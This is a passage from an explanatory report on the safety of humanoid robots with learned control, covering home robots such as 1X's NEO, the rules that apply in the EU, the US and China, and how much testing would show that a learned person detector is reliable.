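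People who want new requirements usually start with robots that work outside safety fences. Prather, in *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, argues that existing standards were designed for static, isolated machines and overlook balance and untrained users. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* contends that traditional functional safety is no longer sufficient once a heavy robot isn't bolted down. Much of this is about robots having legs, and would apply equally to a humanoid running a fixed program. The objection specific to learned control is that limits independent of the controller must either be very strict or depend on detecting people, and that they don't cover everything a general-purpose robot can do wrong.

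The uncovered part can be large. Suppose a robot shelves 100 boxes an hour and leaves one in 10,000 where it could fall. It creates a hazard every 100 hours on average, although nothing in the robot has broken. A speed monitor, however reliable, would not prevent this. Most of the badly placed boxes would never hit anybody, but no part of the safety system would detect them.

The two positions are therefore less opposed than they seem. Existing standards fit the risks that come from the robot's speed, force and range of movement, provided the safety functions stay independent. They fit much less well when the danger comes from the choice of task or object, or when the robot has to keep balancing to stop safely.

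A workable addition to R15.08 would extend its specified operating environment to cover the robot's instructions. The maker would declare which kinds of object, action and place it has tested, and what the robot does when a request falls outside them. The integrator would test a random sample of combinations at the site and repeat part of the sample after each update. If 300 randomly chosen trials produced no dangerous result, the integrator could be about 95% confident that the true rate of dangerous results was below 1%. At just under that rate, a robot handling 100 boxes an hour would still produce almost one dangerous result every hour. The sample could therefore expose a policy that often produces dangerous results, but it couldn't replace the fence or the speed limit.

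## What rules and risks apply when the robot is in a home?

A home has no integrator to test a sample of the robot's tasks on site. The buyer unpacks the robot, decides what it should do and lives with it, usually without training or a written risk assessment. ISO 10218 excludes consumer products, so other rules apply, and most of them let a company sell a home robot without an independent test.

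### What changes at the front door

A warehouse manager can decide who comes near a robot, but in a home it could be a baby, a grandfather with a walking frame, a dog, or a guest who doesn't realise the robot can move. Some of them can't read a warning or step aside in time. Homes also have clutter, changing light and half-hidden objects, as Erikk Cass of iMerit, a company that supplies training data for AI, points out in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (Koetsier, 2026).

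Rooms in homes are also small. In a hallway 90 centimetres wide, a person passing a robot can't keep the 1.09-metre distance required in the earlier example. A robot that trips over a toy on the stairs could fall on anyone below.

The owner can also ask the robot to do tasks that no engineer has assessed, such as steadying a ladder or watching a child in the bath. A robot could stay within every speed and force limit while holding a ladder and still let it slip. A young child can also give the robot instructions, unless it checks who is speaking.

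One advantage of homes is that hardly anyone minds a slow robot. If a needless stop costs 1 cent instead of 10, then under the earlier decision rule the robot should stop even if the chance that an object is a person is only one in a million. An owner can also run the robot while everyone is out, which protects people about as well as a fence does.

### What 1X has disclosed about NEO

NEO is a two-legged humanoid for private homes. It is 1.68 metres tall and weighs 30 kilograms, less than a quarter of the weight of Agility's Digit 5. According to 1X's product page, *NEO*, it can carry 25 kilograms, lift 70, and hold 8 with one arm. These figures and the safety figures below are the company's claims.

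Motors move NEO's joints by pulling on tendons. In many robot arms, a small motor spins fast behind a gearbox, and anyone who pushes the arm also has to turn the motor. The gearbox multiplies the motor's resistance to acceleration by the square of the gear ratio, so a ratio of 100 multiplies it by 10,000 and a ratio of 10 by 100. In its launch announcement, *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), 1X says that strong motors and tendons make the robot's movements gentle. A soft polymer lattice covers the body, and 1X says the covered joints leave no gaps that could pinch a finger.

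The only injury figure 1X gives is a head injury criterion (HIC) below 250. This measure comes from car crash tests. For each short interval of a blow, engineers calculate

T × a^2.5,

where T is the length of the interval in seconds and a is the head's average acceleration in multiples of gravity. The HIC is the highest result. American crash rules allow 700 for an adult dummy and 390 for one representing a 12-month-old, so a value below 250 is reassuring about severe head injuries.

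The score of 250 is much less reassuring about milder injuries. A steady acceleration of 49 times gravity for 15 milliseconds would also produce that score. Accelerating a 4.5-kilogram adult head that hard takes a force of about 2,200 newtons, roughly 17 times the forehead contact limit of 130 newtons. 1X doesn't specify which part of the robot hit the head in its test, at what speed, or whether anyone outside the company checked the result.

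1X lists a maximum speed of 8 metres a second for NEO's hands. If the hand and forearm had an effective mass of only 1 kilogram, the contact formula would allow about 1.8 metres a second for a hit to an adult's chest and 0.26 for one to the face. NEO may well move far more slowly during chores, but 1X doesn't seem to have published the performance level of any safety function that limits its speed, or any independent safety test.

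Bernt Børnich, chief executive of NEO's maker, has said that the robot can't pick up hot, sharp or very heavy things, according to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*. The restriction is sensible, but how well it works depends on how the robot enforces it. A pan looks much the same hot or cold, so a temperature sensor in the hand would be more dependable than a camera.

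### Who has a home humanoid in late 2026?

Customers ordered 10,000 NEOs in the first five days, according to 1X's *NEO Factory* (2026). In April 2026, the company was giving priority to its own employees, who were testing the robots at home, and planned to deliver the first ones to private customers by the end of the year, according to heise online's *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026*. *1X NEO Review (2026)* (Mchunu, 2026) still described NEO as a preorder product on 9 October, so there is almost no public record of how it behaves around customers' families. *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (Merritt, 2026) reports that NEO sometimes falls over.

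The Chinese company UBTech is selling a series of lifelike humanoid robots, the U1, for "emotional companionship", according to China Daily's *Calls for ethical home robot boundaries* (2026). It markets two models to households, a partial-body version for 119,800 yuan (about $17,600) and a full-body version for 169,800 yuan. UBTech had more than 13,000 preorders across the series by July and planned to start deliveries in September.

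A companion robot may never do chores such as carrying a pan, but people are likely to hug it, lean on it and sit close to it. It has to be near people to serve its purpose, so its safety depends much more on gentle contact. UBTech says its companion robot recognises over 20 emotions with more than 90% accuracy, but that doesn't show the robot would notice an arm trapped behind its back.

### A toddler behind a robot with a pan

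Suppose a robot the size and weight of NEO is carrying a pan of hot soup, and a ten-month-old crawls up behind it. The robot steps back so that a drawer can open.

Separation monitoring could prevent this if a sensor covered the floor behind the robot. Say the child and the robot each move at half a metre a second, the safety system reacts in 0.1 seconds, and the robot takes a second and 25 centimetres to reach a balanced stop. With 20 centimetres for reach and measurement errors, the required distance is

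0.55 + 0.05 + 0.25 + 0.20 = 1.05 metres.

Most kitchens have room for that. But 1X lists only one stereo pair of cameras for NEO, which can't look ahead at the drawer and back at the floor at the same time. The separation formula also doesn't cover the case where the robot stops in time but the child keeps crawling, grabs its leg and pulls themselves up underneath the soup.

Limiting motor force doesn't protect a child's fingers under the robot's foot either, because it doesn't reduce the robot's weight. The robot and a 4-kilogram pan together weigh about 330 newtons, and all of that weight rests on one foot during a step. The limit for clamping an adult's hand is 140 newtons, and there is no established limit for a baby's. A soft, wide sole would spread the pressure, but the robot would still have to lift its foot to free the child's fingers.

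The robot has to stop gently enough not to spill the soup. When a pan slows down at a rate a, the surface of the liquid tilts to a slope of a/g. If the robot stops from half a metre a second in 0.3 seconds, the soup in a pan 24 centimetres wide rises about 2 centimetres at the front edge, and sloshing can push it higher. Stopping over a full second reduces the rise to 0.6 centimetres but takes more space. If the robot falls, it releases about 265 joules and spills the soup. If it sat down, as Digit 5 does, it would land on the child.

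A filter that avoids identified objects wouldn't avoid a child it hadn't identified. One that avoids all occupied space would help if a sensor covered the floor and the filter checked the robot's feet and legs as well as its arms. Neither filter would keep the soup away from the child, because the barrier function measures only the gap to solid objects. Designers who anticipated this hazard could add a rule that the pan must never be above or close to anything that might be a person.

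The most reliable protections are simple. A baby gate across the kitchen door keeps a child away from a robot working there, even if all the robot's sensors fail. Preventing the robot from carrying hot liquids removes the risk that it will spill them on someone. The Robot Report describes "no go" zones that owners can set for NEO. These could keep the robot out of a nursery, but a child could still crawl out to where the robot is.

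### When a person is steering

For chores NEO doesn't know, owners can schedule a 1X employee to guide it remotely using a virtual-reality headset. Owners can also steer it from anywhere through an app and a headset. NEO did nothing autonomously in the demonstration that Road to VR describes, though Børnich said it would do most household tasks by itself when it shipped.

A human operator would understand at once that a baby near a hot pan is in danger, but operators are slow to respond. If the images and commands take 0.2 seconds to travel and the operator needs a second to react, a robot walking at NEO's normal 1.4 metres a second covers 1.7 metres before it responds. According to Road to VR, ordinary headsets don't let the operator feel what the robot touches, so an operator might not notice a child pressed against the robot's leg. The operator also can't see the floor behind the robot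 unless a camera covers it.

Privacy can conflict with safety here. 1X may let owners blur people in the operator's view. The operator could still see that somebody is there, but might not see that the person is reaching for the pan. Blurring only faces would be safer. The robot's safety functions should receive the unblurred images and work the same way whoever is steering.

### Which rules apply?

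The closest equivalent to ISO 10218 for home robots is ISO 13482. Its 2014 edition covers personal care robots. A 2024 draft of its replacement, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, covers service robots in general. ISO registered the final draft for formal approval in July 2025, and a copy of ISO's page saved in June 2026 still listed it in the approval phase.

| Rule | Does it bind the maker? | Independent test before sale? | Updates that change behaviour |
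|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 13482 | No, but it can help show compliance with EU law | Only if the maker wants one | No separate clause in the 2024 draft |
| UL 3300 | Not for homes | Only if the maker seeks certification | The certifier normally has to review changes |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Yes, from 20 January 2027 | For certain self-learning safety functions | The maker must assess planned changes in advance |
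| EU General Product Safety Regulation | Yes, since December 2024 | No | The maker must consider learning functions |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Yes, through national laws | No | The maker is liable for defects its updates cause |
| EU AI Act | Yes, from August 2028 for AI in products | Only where product law already requires one | Unplanned changes can require a new assessment |
| US Consumer Product Safety Act | Yes | No, for a home robot in general | No specific rule |
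| China's planned humanoid standards | Not yet | Undecided | Undecided |

### What the voluntary standards cover

The draft of ISO 13482 covers many of the problems in the kitchen scene, with clauses on collisions, instability while the robot carries a load, and autonomous decisions. It makes the manufacturer and supplier responsible for meeting its requirements, which suits a product that no integrator will install. Makers who use ISO 13855, the standard on approach speeds, also have to consider whether its figures apply to children and elderly people.

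The draft might not cover NEO, because it excludes robots that travel faster than 20 kilometres an hour. 1X lists NEO's top running speed as 6.2 metres a second, or about 22 kilometres an hour. A safety function that held the robot to walking speed, which is fast enough for a home, would keep it under that limit.

UL 3300, a North American standard for service, education and entertainment robots, covers fire and shock hazards, movement, and the kinds of people and places the robot is meant for, according to UL (2020). OSHA added it to its list of recognised test standards on 31 December 2025. The listing matters for commercial sites, as UL Solutions' *Navigate robotics compliance standards and regulations* explains, but it doesn't require anyone to certify a robot for a private home. The first public-use robot that UL Solutions certified came from Simbe, which makes robots that scan shop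 shelves, according to IMPO's *Safety Group Gives First Certification to Customer-Facing Robot*. A shelf-scanning robot is much easier to assess than one that picks things up in a kitchen.

### European law

The Machinery Regulation applies directly in every EU country. For most machines, the maker assesses the product and declares that it complies. But an outside body must assess safety functions that use machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". A person detector that keeps learning after sale would clearly need this outside assessment. A maker could argue that a detector with fixed parameters does not need it, even if the maker replaces the network every month.

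The regulation also may not cover every home robot, because it excludes many electrical household appliances, which come under other product laws. A company might argue that a robot for chores is one of these appliances. However, an annex in the draft of ISO 13482 links the draft's clauses to the regulation's requirements, which suggests that the regulation does cover such robots.

Where the regulation applies, its record-keeping rules would help investigators after an accident. Machines with self-evolving behaviour must record data about safety-related decisions and keep it for a year. They must also keep a log of safety software versions for five years after each upload. Investigators could use these records to find out whether an update changed the detector shortly before it failed to detect a child.

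Jang and colleagues promise that NEO's abilities will grow with each update, which is central to its appeal. Under the regulation, a change can count as a substantial modification if the maker didn't plan it and it creates a risk that requires new protective measures. Whoever makes such a change must assess the machine again. The maker must consider the risks of planned changes before sale, which is hard to do properly if it knows only that next year's network will do more than this year's.

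The General Product Safety Regulation fills gaps left by more specific laws. It requires makers to consider children, older people and disabled people, and to report accidents that cause death or serious harm.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products, including software, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that a defect caused the injury, but not that the maker was careless, and a court can presume the defect if the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove. 1X plans to expand beyond the United States in 2027, so NEOs sold in the EU should be covered. If an employee was steering the robot, the family might have to argue instead that the employee was negligent, and the logs may be the only evidence of whether the employee or the robot's software was in control.

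The AI Act treats a learned detector as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that already needs an outside assessment. The requirements for such products were due to take effect in August 2027, but EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone them to 2 August 2028. They also agreed to handle AI in machinery mainly through the Machinery Regulation. The first European buyers of home humanoids will therefore have to rely on product safety and liability law.

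### American and Chinese rules

The Consumer Product Safety Commission doesn't approve home robots before they go on sale and acts mainly after something has gone wrong. A company must report to the agency within 24 hours of getting information that reasonably suggests a defect could create a substantial hazard, even if nobody has been injured. The company has up to ten working days to investigate whether its information meets that test. Companies agree to most recalls voluntarily, though the agency can also order one. The repair in a recall could be a software update, which might reach every connected robot in a day.

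This duty could cover some of the near misses that workplace records leave out. If a company's logs show that a detector regularly misses crawling children, the company may have to report the problem before a robot hurts a child. But the law doesn't require the company to collect such logs, so it may have less to report if it keeps fewer records.

One American rule can keep a humanoid off the market on national security grounds. In July 2026 the communications regulator, the FCC, barred new foreign-made advanced robots from receiving the authorisation they generally need for sale, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Les restrictions de la FCC sur les robots pourraient accélérer le passage* (2026). The ban could keep out a foreign robot even if it had passed every contact test, and domestic robots could still go on sale without any such tests.

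China plans mandatory standards for the mechanical safety of humanoids, which could limit how hard a robot may press or hit. A July 2026 industry initiative on companion robots mainly covers ethical boundaries, according to China Daily, and isn't binding on UBTech or anyone else.

### Should homes wait?

Agility Robotics argues that humanoids should start in factories and warehouses, where a company can check its assumptions about the people and the space. Shops, hospitals and eventually homes would follow as the evidence grows. This order suits Agility's business of selling heavy industrial robots, but the argument doesn't depend on that. In a factory or warehouse, workers can report near misses, supervisors can keep children out, and engineers can put the barriers back if something goes wrong.

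1X argues for starting in homes because NEO is light and soft, and because it needs experience in homes to get better at working in them. Børnich told *The Wall Street Journal* that the company can't improve the product without customers' data. In a fall, NEO would release less than a quarter of the energy that Digit 5 would, so it would be odd to keep the 30-kilogram NEO out of homes until the 129-kilogram Digit 5 is safe.

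The disagreement is partly about which evidence from warehouses also applies to homes. Warehouse data can show how often a robot's stop function fails or how often the robot falls on a flat floor, and much of that would be useful in a home if the hardware were the same. But warehouses have no babies, so data from them can't show how well a detector finds a baby under a table, and waiting for industrial evidence alone would never settle the question.

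But 1X could collect much of the missing data without families with small children, by using employees' homes, empty houses and realistic child dummies. If all 10,000 NEOs ordered in the first five days ran for two hours a day, they would accumulate 7.3 million hours in a year. A safety function that barely met performance level d could fail dangerously about seven times in those hours. A large launch would reveal such failures quickly, but it would expose customers to them.

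A reasonable compromise would be to sell light robots, with hardware that prevents them from handling hot or sharp objects, to adults who agree to run them only when no child or frail person is within reach. This would exclude some of the people who might benefit most. Someone who can't get out of a chair may gain more from a robot than a busy professional, but is also less able to move out of its way. 1X says that help for elderly and disabled people is still being refined, according to Abdullahi in *1X's $20K Robot Targets US Homes in 2026*.

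## How much evidence would show that a learned person detector is reliable enough?

Early deployments, whether in warehouses or homes, help later customers only if the robots produce useful evidence. For a robot without a fence, the most important evidence is how often its person detector fails. Industrial robotics has long had a target for dangerous failures, performance level d, which requires less than one per million hours. That limit covers the whole safety function, from the sensor to the brakes, so the detector can account for only part of it.

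Suppose a robot meets ten people an hour and has to react to every one. To reach level d, it must miss fewer than one person in 10 million. A detector that finds 99% of people misses one every ten hours of operation, which is 100,000 times the limit. If only one encounter in 100 brings somebody close enough to need protection, the rate of dangerous misses is still 1,000 times the limit.

### A figure made for relays

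Engineers developed these failure rates for parts such as relays, which wear out or stick at unpredictable times. They look up the average failure rate of each part, add the rates together, and adjust for duplicate circuits and self-checks. Two relays from the same batch rarely fail at the same time, so the second usually still works when the first sticks.

A trained neural network doesn't wear out, and it normally gives the same output for the same image. If it misses someone in dark clothes crouching beside a pallet, it will miss them again tomorrow, and so will every other robot with the same network. Safety engineers call this a systematic failure, meaning one that has a definite cause and goes away only if somebody changes the product's design, manufacture or use.

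The failure rate therefore depends on the site as well as the detector. If workers crouch beside pallets once a year in one warehouse and 50 times a day in another, the same detector will fail in this way more than 10,000 times as often in the second.

Ordinary safety software also fails systematically. Engineers show that it works by writing down what it must do, tracing each requirement to the code, and reviewing and testing the result, not by running it for a million hours. ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, explain why this is difficult for a neural network in technical report TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards republished unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). For a network, training data take the place of a written specification of its behaviour. Even a simple goal such as detecting every pedestrian is hard to specify,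 because someone would have to define every form a pedestrian can take, including a person in a wheelchair.

TR 5469 also notes that random hardware errors seldom disrupt deep neural networks. A supplier could therefore truthfully claim level d for the computer that runs a detector even if the detector's network misses one person in 100. A buyer should ask whether the claim covers the computer or the network.

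### Three million hours

If nobody can establish the failure rate by inspecting the network, someone has to measure it. Suppose dangerous failures happen independently at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability of having none in N hours is then

e^(−λN).

This falls to 5% when λN = ln 20, or about 3. So if a detector runs for N hours without a dangerous failure, its developers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/N. The table shows how many failure-free hours each performance level requires, and how long a fleet of 500 robots working 20 hours a day would take to accumulate them.

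| Performance level | Dangerous failures allowed per million hours | Failure-free hours needed | Time for 500 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 100 | 30,000 | 3 days |
| b | 10 | 300,000 | 30 days |
| c | 3 | 1 million | 100 days |
| d | 1 | 3 million | 300 days |
| e | 0.1 | 30 million | 8 years |

A single failure raises the test time required for level d from 3 million hours to about 4.7 million, and a second raises it to 6.3 million. The detector also has to be much better than level d requires to have a good chance of passing. If its true failure rate is half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of completing 3 million hours without a failure. If the rate is a tenth of the limit, the chance is 74%.

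The calculation assumes that somebody would notice every failure and that the robot meets people as often during the test as it will in use. Time spent in an empty aisle doesn't test whether the detector misses people, so encounters are a better unit than hours. For the robot that meets ten people an hour, 3 million hours means 30 million encounters, about 150 times the number of pedestrians in the largest of the street tests described earlier.

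### What Agility's 65,000 hours are worth

Agility had logged more than 65,000 hours of operation when it unveiled Digit 5 in September 2026, according to Claims Journal. *Agility Launches Digit 5* (Koetsier, 2026) attributes these hours to the previous Digit model.

Even if a person detector had been tested for all 65,000 hours without a dangerous failure, the 95% upper limit on its dangerous failure rate would be 3/65,000 per hour, or about one failure per 22,000 hours. That is 46 times the maximum rate for level d and low enough only for level a.

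The hours are much weaker evidence than that, because barriers kept people out of the robots' reach. The Digits at a car-parts factory owned by Schaeffler, one of Agility's main customers, had no equipment for detecting people nearby. Agility can use the hours to estimate how often a Digit falls or its motors fail, but they are almost no use for estimating how often Digit 5 will miss a person.

Agility could still test the new detector safely on fenced robots by letting it record people walking past without giving it control of anything. A ceiling camera or a human reviewer could then count the people it missed. But the recordings would contain few people at arm's length, who most need protection.

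### Starting again after every update

Strictly speaking, each new version of a detector is a new product. Retraining a detector, like retraining a policy, can have side effects, and TR 5469 warns that data added to reduce one risk can affect how the network handles the others.

If a developer released a new version every month, 500 robots would accumulate only 300,000 hours with each one. This is enough for level b, but the fleet could run for decades without qualifying for a higher level. Reaching level d within a month would take 5,000 robots and no failures.

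Detectors are easier to retest than policies. When a policy changes, the robot moves differently, so old recordings no longer show what would have happened. A detector only has to find the people in the images, so developers can run a new version on every saved encounter. But they also want to train the new version on the people the old one missed, and recordings used for training no longer provide an independent test. Moving the camera also makes old recordings less useful, even if the network stays the same.

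The simplest remedy is to update the detector rarely. The policy can change every month if the detector is a separate network.

### Can two sensors replace millions of hours?

Suppose a camera-based network misses one person in 1,000 and a thermal sensor misses one in 10,000. If the robot stops when either detects someone, and their misses are independent, both will miss

1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1 person in 10 million.

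This just reaches the target for the robot that meets ten people an hour. Testing also looks far more manageable, because developers would need 3,000 encounters without a miss for the camera and 30,000 for the thermal sensor, instead of 30 million for the pair.

This reduction in testing depends almost entirely on the two sensors failing independently. Suppose that in one encounter out of 100,000 the person is behind a carton that blocks both sensors. The pair then misses about one person in 99,000, which is about 100 times the limit of one in 10 million, and improving either sensor makes almost no difference. Developers would again need 30 million encounters to show by testing alone that such shared failures happen less than once in 10 million encounters.

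Engineers therefore need a physical reason to believe that the sensors fail in different situations. TR 5469 suggests using different teams, labelling rules, training data, computers and kinds of sensor. Different kinds of sensor probably help most, because two networks that share a camera can fail together. Dark clothing can hide a person from an infrared depth sensor but not from a thermal one, and a hot room can do the reverse. Neither can detect a person behind a carton, so the second sensor should preferably be in a different place, as in FORT Robotics' external systems for Digit.

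A second sensor also adds its false alarms to those of the first. If each sensor stops the robot needlessly five times a day, the two together may stop it ten times.

### Staging the rare cases

Waiting for rare situations to happen by chance is slow. Suppose the person is lying on the floor in one of every 10,000 encounters. A fleet of 500 robots, each meeting 200 people a day, would take 300 days to meet 3,000 such people. A test team using realistic dummies could stage 3,000 cases in 250 hours, at five minutes per trial.

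If the detector succeeded in all 3,000 trials, its miss rate for people on the floor would probably be below one in 1,000. Since they make up one encounter in 10,000, they would add at most one miss per 10 million encounters. That limit still equals the whole allowance, so the team would need about 30,000 trials to show that this situation uses no more than a tenth of it. The trials would also have to vary, because finding the same dummy on the same carpet 3,000 times would be little evidence that the detector can find a child under a table.

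TR 5469 sets out what to check in such tests. Developers should have data for every dangerous scenario in the risk assessment, covering the reasonable variations of each. The data should be plentiful and diverse enough to cover the states the system can get into. The results should also stay the same when the input changes in ways a person would consider unimportant. If a detector finds a crouching worker but loses them when the lights flicker, it fails this check even if its average score is excellent.

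Simulation can supply far more cases. A thousand computers running in real time would get through 3 million hours in 125 days. The simulator records exactly where each person is, and engineers can introduce faults that would be dangerous or expensive to create in a real building. But they also need to test the simulator against reality. If its artificial people are easier to detect than real ones, it will understate how often the detector misses people, and running it for longer won't correct that. The simulator also contains only the situations that somebody thought to include.

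Showing that the detector is reliable enough still requires a huge number of ordinary encounters. Most of the people a robot encounters are standing in plain view, so missing even one in a million of them would exceed the allowance.

### Watching the robots at work

A detector may get worse after a robot enters service, even if nobody changes it, because a warehouse issues new winter jackets or replaces its lamps. One of Agility Robotics' two principles for AI in safety functions is to measure how well its models work and where they fail before deployment, and then to monitor them in use for poor performance and unexpected conditions.

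Missed people are hard to monitor because they don't appear in the detector's log. A network can also be highly confident when it is wrong. To find misses, a company needs a second source, such as a ceiling camera, a record of people who touched the robot, or reviewers who watch randomly chosen video. Reviewers who checked 1% of encounters would find about one in every 100 misses.

Monitoring can also let operators relax restrictions gradually. They could run the robots first behind fences, then without fences at a speed that keeps contact within the force limits, and raise the speed only after enough encounters without a miss. Most failures would then happen while the consequences are mild.

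### A written safety case

Developers have to combine these kinds of evidence, usually in a safety case, which is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, with evidence for each step. For a warehouse robot, the argument might be that the detector and a thermal sensor rarely miss the same person, that the robot stops in time when either detects someone, and that a speed limit prevents serious injury when both miss them. An assessor can then challenge each step separately.

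The speed limit can lower the required performance level, which depends partly on how bad the injury could be. If a missed person would suffer a bruise instead of a broken skull, the detector may need only level b or c, which would reduce the number of failure-free hours required to between 300,000 and 1 million.

A good safety case also lists what would invalidate it, such as a new camera position, a different kind of site or more than a given number of misses in a month. The main weakness of a safety case is that the company usually writes it and chooses the evidence, so the assessor should see the raw records of misses and near misses.

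### The rules for AI in safety functions

*Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) points out that IEC 61508, the general standard on the reliability of safety systems, doesn't recommend AI at safety integrity level 2 or above. Level 2 covers the same range of failure rates as performance level d. The concerns include whether engineers can understand the software, predict its behaviour and test it. The standard doesn't ban AI at these levels. Its entry is also about AI for correcting faults, so a developer could dispute whether it covers a person detector.

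TR 5469 is more accommodating. It offers an example of a scheme that sorts AI by how close it is to the safety function:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Possible example on a robot |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Can make decisions within the safety system | A detector that decides whether the robot stops |
| A2 | Works within the safety system but makes no such decisions | A network that checks whether a lens is dirty |
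| B1 | Helps develop a safety system that can make automated decisions | A tool that helps write the stop software |
| B2 | Helps develop a safety system that makes no automated decisions | A tool that helps write a fault display |
| C | Is outside the safety function but affects it indirectly | A detector that slows the robot early, so that a laser scanner has to stop it less often |
| D | Is outside the safety function and cannot affect it | A separate display that warns staff of approaching robots |

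A second scale describes the technology. In class I, existing safety standards are sufficient. In class II, they cover part of the problem, and developers can fill the gap with additional methods. In class III, no known methods are adequate. Deep-learning models are likely to be in class II or III. A detector at level A1 has a difficult route to approval if it is in class II and no route if it is in class III, but developers can reasonably disagree about which class their network belongs in. At every level except D, the scheme also rules out networks that keep learning in service.

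Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*, give an example of level D. Their AI forecasts how leaking hydrogen will spread while a ship refuels, so that operators can act early. An independent system with conventional logic shuts everything down if the gas reaches a dangerous concentration, whatever the AI forecasts. A robot's person detector is harder to separate from the safety system in this way, because often no conventional sensor can do its job.

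TR 5469 doesn't set an acceptable miss rate or lower the target for AI. It is also only guidance, which nobody has to follow, as the certification company Nemko explains. Its successor, TS 22440, will contain requirements. Developers should use the first part, on requirements, together with existing safety standards, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes a second part with guidance, and a third will give examples. The comment period on the third part's committee draft closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*. In October, Flehmig and colleagues still described TS 22440 as a committee draft and wrote that no standard on the subject existed.

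### What a certificate covers

Companies can seek certification before TS 22440 is finished, but customers need to check what the certificate covers, which might be a chip, an operating system, a detector or a whole robot. A certificate for the chip doesn't show how many people the detector misses.

NVIDIA runs an inspection laboratory that helps companies prepare products built on its Halos safety system for certification. ANAB, an American accreditation board, has accredited the laboratory as competent and impartial enough to evaluate such systems, but the accreditation doesn't show that any particular robot is safe. According to NVIDIA, six certification companies, including TÜV Rheinland and UL Solutions, recognise the laboratory as part of their process. A third party must still issue the final certificate, which is important because NVIDIA sells the computers on which these products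 run.

Agility plans to have the laboratory examine Digit's safety software, AI components and cybersecurity. NVIDIA lists TR 5469 among the standards for this work, but TR 5469 contains no requirements, so a product can't pass or fail it. TÜV SÜD has already inspected the Thor chip and the Halos Core software against ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for cars. That inspection can give some confidence in the computer, but it doesn't test whether a network detects a warehouse worker behind a pallet.

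### Should robots rely on learned detectors at all?

Supporters of learned detectors can point out that laser scanners and proximity sensors can't tell people from other moving objects, as Bricher and Müller note. Agility's chief executive told McKinsey that a robot coming down an aisle has to recognise that she is a human and "not a stone pillar". Supporters can also point out that nobody asks forklift drivers for 3 million hours of evidence, although drivers fail to notice people too.

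The title of EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (2026) sums up the opposing position. Nobody can list everything a network will miss, and it gives no sign when it misses someone. The comparison with drivers is also weaker than it seems, because drivers make mistakes separately, while a fleet of robots can share the same blind spot. And if people believe that robots always see them, they will probably walk closer, making each miss more dangerous.

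Much of this disagreement disappears if the detector can only make the robot more cautious. Suppose a laser scanner already stops the robot for anything at shin height, and a learned detector adds stops for people who lean over a table. If the detector finds 99% of these people, it prevents most of the remaining danger. Three hundred varied trials without a miss would be reasonable evidence that it finds that many. When the detector fails, the robot is no more dangerous than it was with the scanner alone, provided nobody has raised the robot's speed or moved people closer because of the detector.

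The evidence has to be far stronger if the detector can make the robot less cautious, for example by letting it drive at full speed towards something because the network has classified it as a cart. A mistake then removes protection that the scanner would have provided. Developers should have to meet the full target of 3 million hours, or an equally convincing combination of other evidence, before letting a learned detector overrule a simpler sensor.
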